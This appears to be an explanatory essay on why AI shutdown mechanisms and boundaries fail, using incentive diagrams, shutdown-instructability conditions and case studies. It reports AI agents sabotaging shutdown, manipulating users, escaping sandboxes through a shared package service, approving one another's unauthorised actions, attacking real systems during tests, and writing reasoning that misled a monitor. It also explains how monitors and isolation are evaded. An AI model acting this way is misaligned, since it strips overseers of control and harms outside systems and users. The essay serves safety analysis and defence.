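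Finally, some effects continue after a system is stopped. Payments that an agent has already queued at the bank will still go out, and if a tank controller has ordered fuel for the next morning, a lorry will still come to a tank that nobody is watching.

### Why the reliability figure misleads

Suppose random faults cause a stop to fail in 1% of demands, and the controlled system defeats it in 5% of demands. If the two are independent, the stop works in 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of demands and fails in about 6%. An engineer who tested only for random faults would report a failure rate of 1%.

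Better hardware reduces the total failure probability only slightly. Cutting random failures to one in 1,000 lowers it from 5.95% to 5.1%. Adding a second stop instead, with independent random failures but reliance on the same records, lowers it to 5.01%. The failure-on-demand calculation for valves and sensors includes a term for shared causes, but engineers estimate that term from past faults, and a system that finds a new way around its stop adds a cause that was not in the data.

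The 5% may also grow with capability. If it doubles with each of the next two models, total failures rise to about 11% and then 21%, even if the stop mechanism stays the same. A single model's rate also varies. Perez reports experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Perez also reports a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of misaligned behaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16%. Both figures come from artificial settings, so neither can replace the 5% in a real calculation.

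An average success rate also doesn't show which demands fail. Unlike random faults, an agent can target the most valuable cases. Suppose a stop should block 100 payments, 95 worth 1,000 euros each and five worth 100,000 each. If the agent gets around the stop only for the five large ones, the stop has a 95% success rate but leaves 84% of the money unprotected.

Finding these failures requires a live test of the real agent, with its real tools and access. Testing for random faults doesn't reveal them. Replacing the model with a script that keeps proposing payments doesn't either, because a script doesn't rewrite the supplier list or make a manager less attentive.

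### When a system has an incentive to interfere

A diagram can show where to look before anyone runs such a test. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows connect an agent's decision to the things it affects and finally to the agent's score. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts to earn clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. A user with stronger emotions may be easier to predict, so the system can earn more clicks by provoking those emotions.

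They define an *instrumental control incentive* for a single decision. Take the agent's best policy and replace some variable *X* with the value it would have had under another decision *d*, leaving the decision's other effects alone. The agent has an incentive to control *X* if, for every best policy,

E[score, with *X* as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[score]

where E means the expected value. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

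decision → *X* → score

The incentive can exist only if there is such a path, and even then it depends on the numbers.

For the invoice agent, let *X* be the manager's opinion of a payment. Suppose the manager approves 90% of payments after reading a full summary and 98% after a short, confident one. If the agent earns one point for each approved payment, the confident summary earns it an average of 0.08 more points per payment. The company can remove the first arrow by having a separate program prepare the summary from the invoice and the bank's records, provided the agent has no other way to reach the manager. Or it can remove the second arrow by scoring the agent on whether an auditor finds the proposal correct, regardless of the manager's decision. This works only if the auditor doesn't see the agent's summary, which could otherwise influence the auditor's judgment too.

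Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to the recommender. They reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

Removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidents. An agent that gains nothing from changing the supplier list may still damage it while merging duplicate entries, so the arrow from the decision to the list needs attention even if no arrow leads from the list to the score. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are only as good as the designer's knowledge of what affects what. They are best used to plan inspections. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), presents them as a way to find the points that "need extra protection".

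### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A boundary can fail because the agent ignores a stop order or because the human never gives one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate these failures with a model in which the agent chooses an action, the human requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent then chooses how to respond. In their example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking can steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or it can open a new window after the user has asked.

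Let *H* = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown, *S* = 0 that the system has shut down, and *U* the value of the outcome to the human. The system counts as shut down only if any agents it created have stopped too. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If someone sets the request to "stop", whatever led up to it, the system always shuts down.
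- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour leaves the human able to judge. The human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping.
- **Caution:** E[*U* if the system shuts down] ≥ 0. Shutting down doesn't leave the human worse off than a neutral starting point.

Together these guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping looks better than carrying on, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is worth zero or more.

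The replay tests described earlier supply the stop request, so they measure only the agent's obedience. To measure the manager's vigilance, a company could plant 20 harmless but serious-looking errors in the agent's work and count how often the manager, working from the usual reports, orders a stop. If the manager does so 14 times and the agent obeys 99.7% of orders, the agent would be stopped in about 70% of such cases, and improving its obedience would barely raise that figure.

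The caution condition covers cases where an agent would obey a stop order but its manager has good reason not to give one. Suppose the invoice agent has become the company's only record of its debts, so switching it off would cost 10,000 euros in lost discounts and disputes. It is also making errors that will cost 8,000 euros. A vigilant manager leaves it running because stopping it would cost more. The agent may have become indispensable without planning to. A second, up-to-date copy of the payables list would remove much of the problem.

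A system can also stop whenever it should and still leave its user with no control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot like this, which manipulates its user, works out what the user originally wanted, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user requests. If the user's only wish were for the chatbot to obey, the chatbot would fail completely. They prove that, excluding changes of mind that make people less vigilant, an agent continues to serve people who change their minds only if it obeys them and ensures they are vigilant.

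### Three boundaries with a false assumption

#### Volkswagen's emissions tests

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars turned the full emissions controls on only during tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Regulators had assumed that a car would control its emissions on the road as it did in the laboratory. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the error, because the cars would have passed each time.

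People designed this deception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* alleges that employees, at their managers' direction, created software to recognise the official test because they couldn't build a marketable engine that met the limits. It also alleges that engineers suspected in 2012 that some cars were stuck in test mode on the road, which was wearing out their exhaust systems, and that two supervisors who heard this encouraged further concealment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat*.

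An outside measurement exposed the scheme. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, CARB, the California air regulator, credits researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation with raising the questions that led to the investigation. Perez contrasts this case with AI agents. The law could treat the cars as inert and pursue the people behind them, whereas an AI agent may corrupt the evidence for a stop without anyone having designed it to.

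#### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used the service to exchange messages and reach outside systems. The agents were in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers for running tests. All the sandboxes could use the package service, which had internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and assumed that they kept the agents away from the internet and from one another. A causal diagram based on that assumption would have left out the path through the package service.

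The messages also invalidated the assumption that agents escape independently. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one escapes is 9.5%, and on average 0.1 agents escape. If the first to succeed can tell the rest, the chance of any escape is still 9.5%, but all 1,000 may get out, which would raise the average to 95.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what that meant. Staff rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but within days the agents had found new ways through.

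Approval failed among the agents too. One agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Waiting for permission provides little protection if any other agent can grant it.

#### Tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic examined four incidents in which a configuration error gave models internet access during an outside partner's cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, and the models had been told they had no access. In the worst case, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and ending the run would not have removed it from them.

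In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim in its September assessment, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

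One of Anthropic's own monitors, which reviews a run afterwards and reads the model's reasoning, would have made a similar mistake. In the Mythos 5 case, it judged from that reasoning that no real harm was occurring. It caught the other incidents, and a separate set of monitors that block actions live reliably caught this behaviour. A model's reasoning is useful evidence, but the model writes it, so a sensible rule is to use it to raise alarms but never to cancel them.

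### What separation costs

Most remedies remove something that the boundary shares with the controlled system. Each one costs money or time, or blocks some legitimate work.

| Remedy | On the invoice agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | The gateway reads past payments from the bank instead of the ledger | A second data feed, and staff time when the two disagree |
| No write access to the check's inputs | Someone else maintains the supplier list | New suppliers wait for that person |
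| Separate credentials | The agent's accounts can't open the gateway's rules, key or log | More accounts to manage, and slower repairs |
| Permissions that lapse | Payments need a renewal every morning | A missed renewal stops good payments |
| Limits set in advance | The agent can pay at most 20,000 euros a day | Larger invoices wait for a person |

Independent measurement exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and it often takes little work. If the ledger and the bank's records differ for harmless reasons on one payment in 200, a company making 50 payments a day will have one false alarm every four days on average. But the bank's records have to reach the checker without passing through the agent. If the agent downloads them and saves them to a folder, they are no longer an independent source, because the agent could have altered them.

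People usually resist removing write access because editing records is part of the agent's job. The invoice agent has to mark invoices as paid. It can do so by adding to a log whose existing entries it can't change or delete, while the gateway bases its decisions on the bank's data. The company then has to reconcile the log with the bank's data, but having both lets it notice when one is false.

A permission that lapses helps only if the agent can't supply the evidence for renewing it. If a program renews the permission whenever the agent reports that it is working normally, the agent is renewing its own permission. A clerk who compares the bank statement with the invoices provides better evidence, and at five minutes every working day this takes about 21 hours a year.

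Limits set in advance are the only remedy in the table that still works if the stop fails completely. Perez compares them to railway rules. Physics determines how long a train takes to brake, so regulators limit its speed until the available brakes are good enough. If the company takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and halt an agent that can send 4,000 euros a minute, the loss could reach 120,000 euros. A daily limit of 20,000 euros would cap the loss at that amount, even if nobody noticed the fault until evening. Limits matter most where actions can't be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective in those cases. The paper adds that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using, and a low daily limit has this drawback.

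These costs are much larger for an AI developer. After the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. It also told staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule will stop some harmless work, but it keeps a dangerous run from continuing just because staff are unsure whether the alert is real.

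### Is separation enough?

On one view, a well-separated boundary is sufficient whatever the agent's goals. Revoking a credential works on a hostile agent as well as on a friendly one. Clark points to AI control, a research programme that designs oversight to hold even against a model trying to subvert it. The recent incidents offer some support for this view. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and the monitors OpenAI was missing would have given more than a day's warning had they been in place.

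On the opposing view, any boundary fails against a capable enough agent unless the agent is also corrigible, because the incentive to avoid being stopped that Clark describes never goes away. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's sandbox, which had passed its tests but failed because of flaws nobody knew about. Isolation is also not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

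Separation lowers the chance that an attempt to get around the boundary succeeds, while corrigibility lowers the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 different, independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% still leaves a 9.5% chance over 100 attempts. Such persistence is realistic. In the July incident, agents that had no way to finish their tasks and no habit of giving up kept looking for other ways. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the incident, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones the agents discussed in their messages.

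But nobody can yet certify that an agent is corrigible. Carey and Everitt found that none of the three earlier methods they examined reliably makes an agent shutdown instructable. Their own method does, but it needs an accurate account of what the human values, and a designer who had one would have much less need for a stop. Training has helped somewhat. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. A good boundary is more effective when an agent attempts fewer harmful actions, but an agent that attempts them in about 30% of runs still needs a boundary.

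How much corrigibility matters therefore depends on how many routes the agent could find around the boundary. An invoice agent has few if it can't run commands and can reach money only through a gateway on another machine. Separation is probably enough there, and the remaining risk lies mostly with the people and records behind the gateway. An agent that writes and runs its own code on shared computers has more routes than anyone can list, so its operators need good evidence of its behaviour as well as a strong boundary. Until they have both, they should restrict its access enough that they could tolerate the loss if the boundary failed entirely. They should also repeat the whole inspection whenever they install a new model, since the boundary may have held only because the old model never found the way around it.
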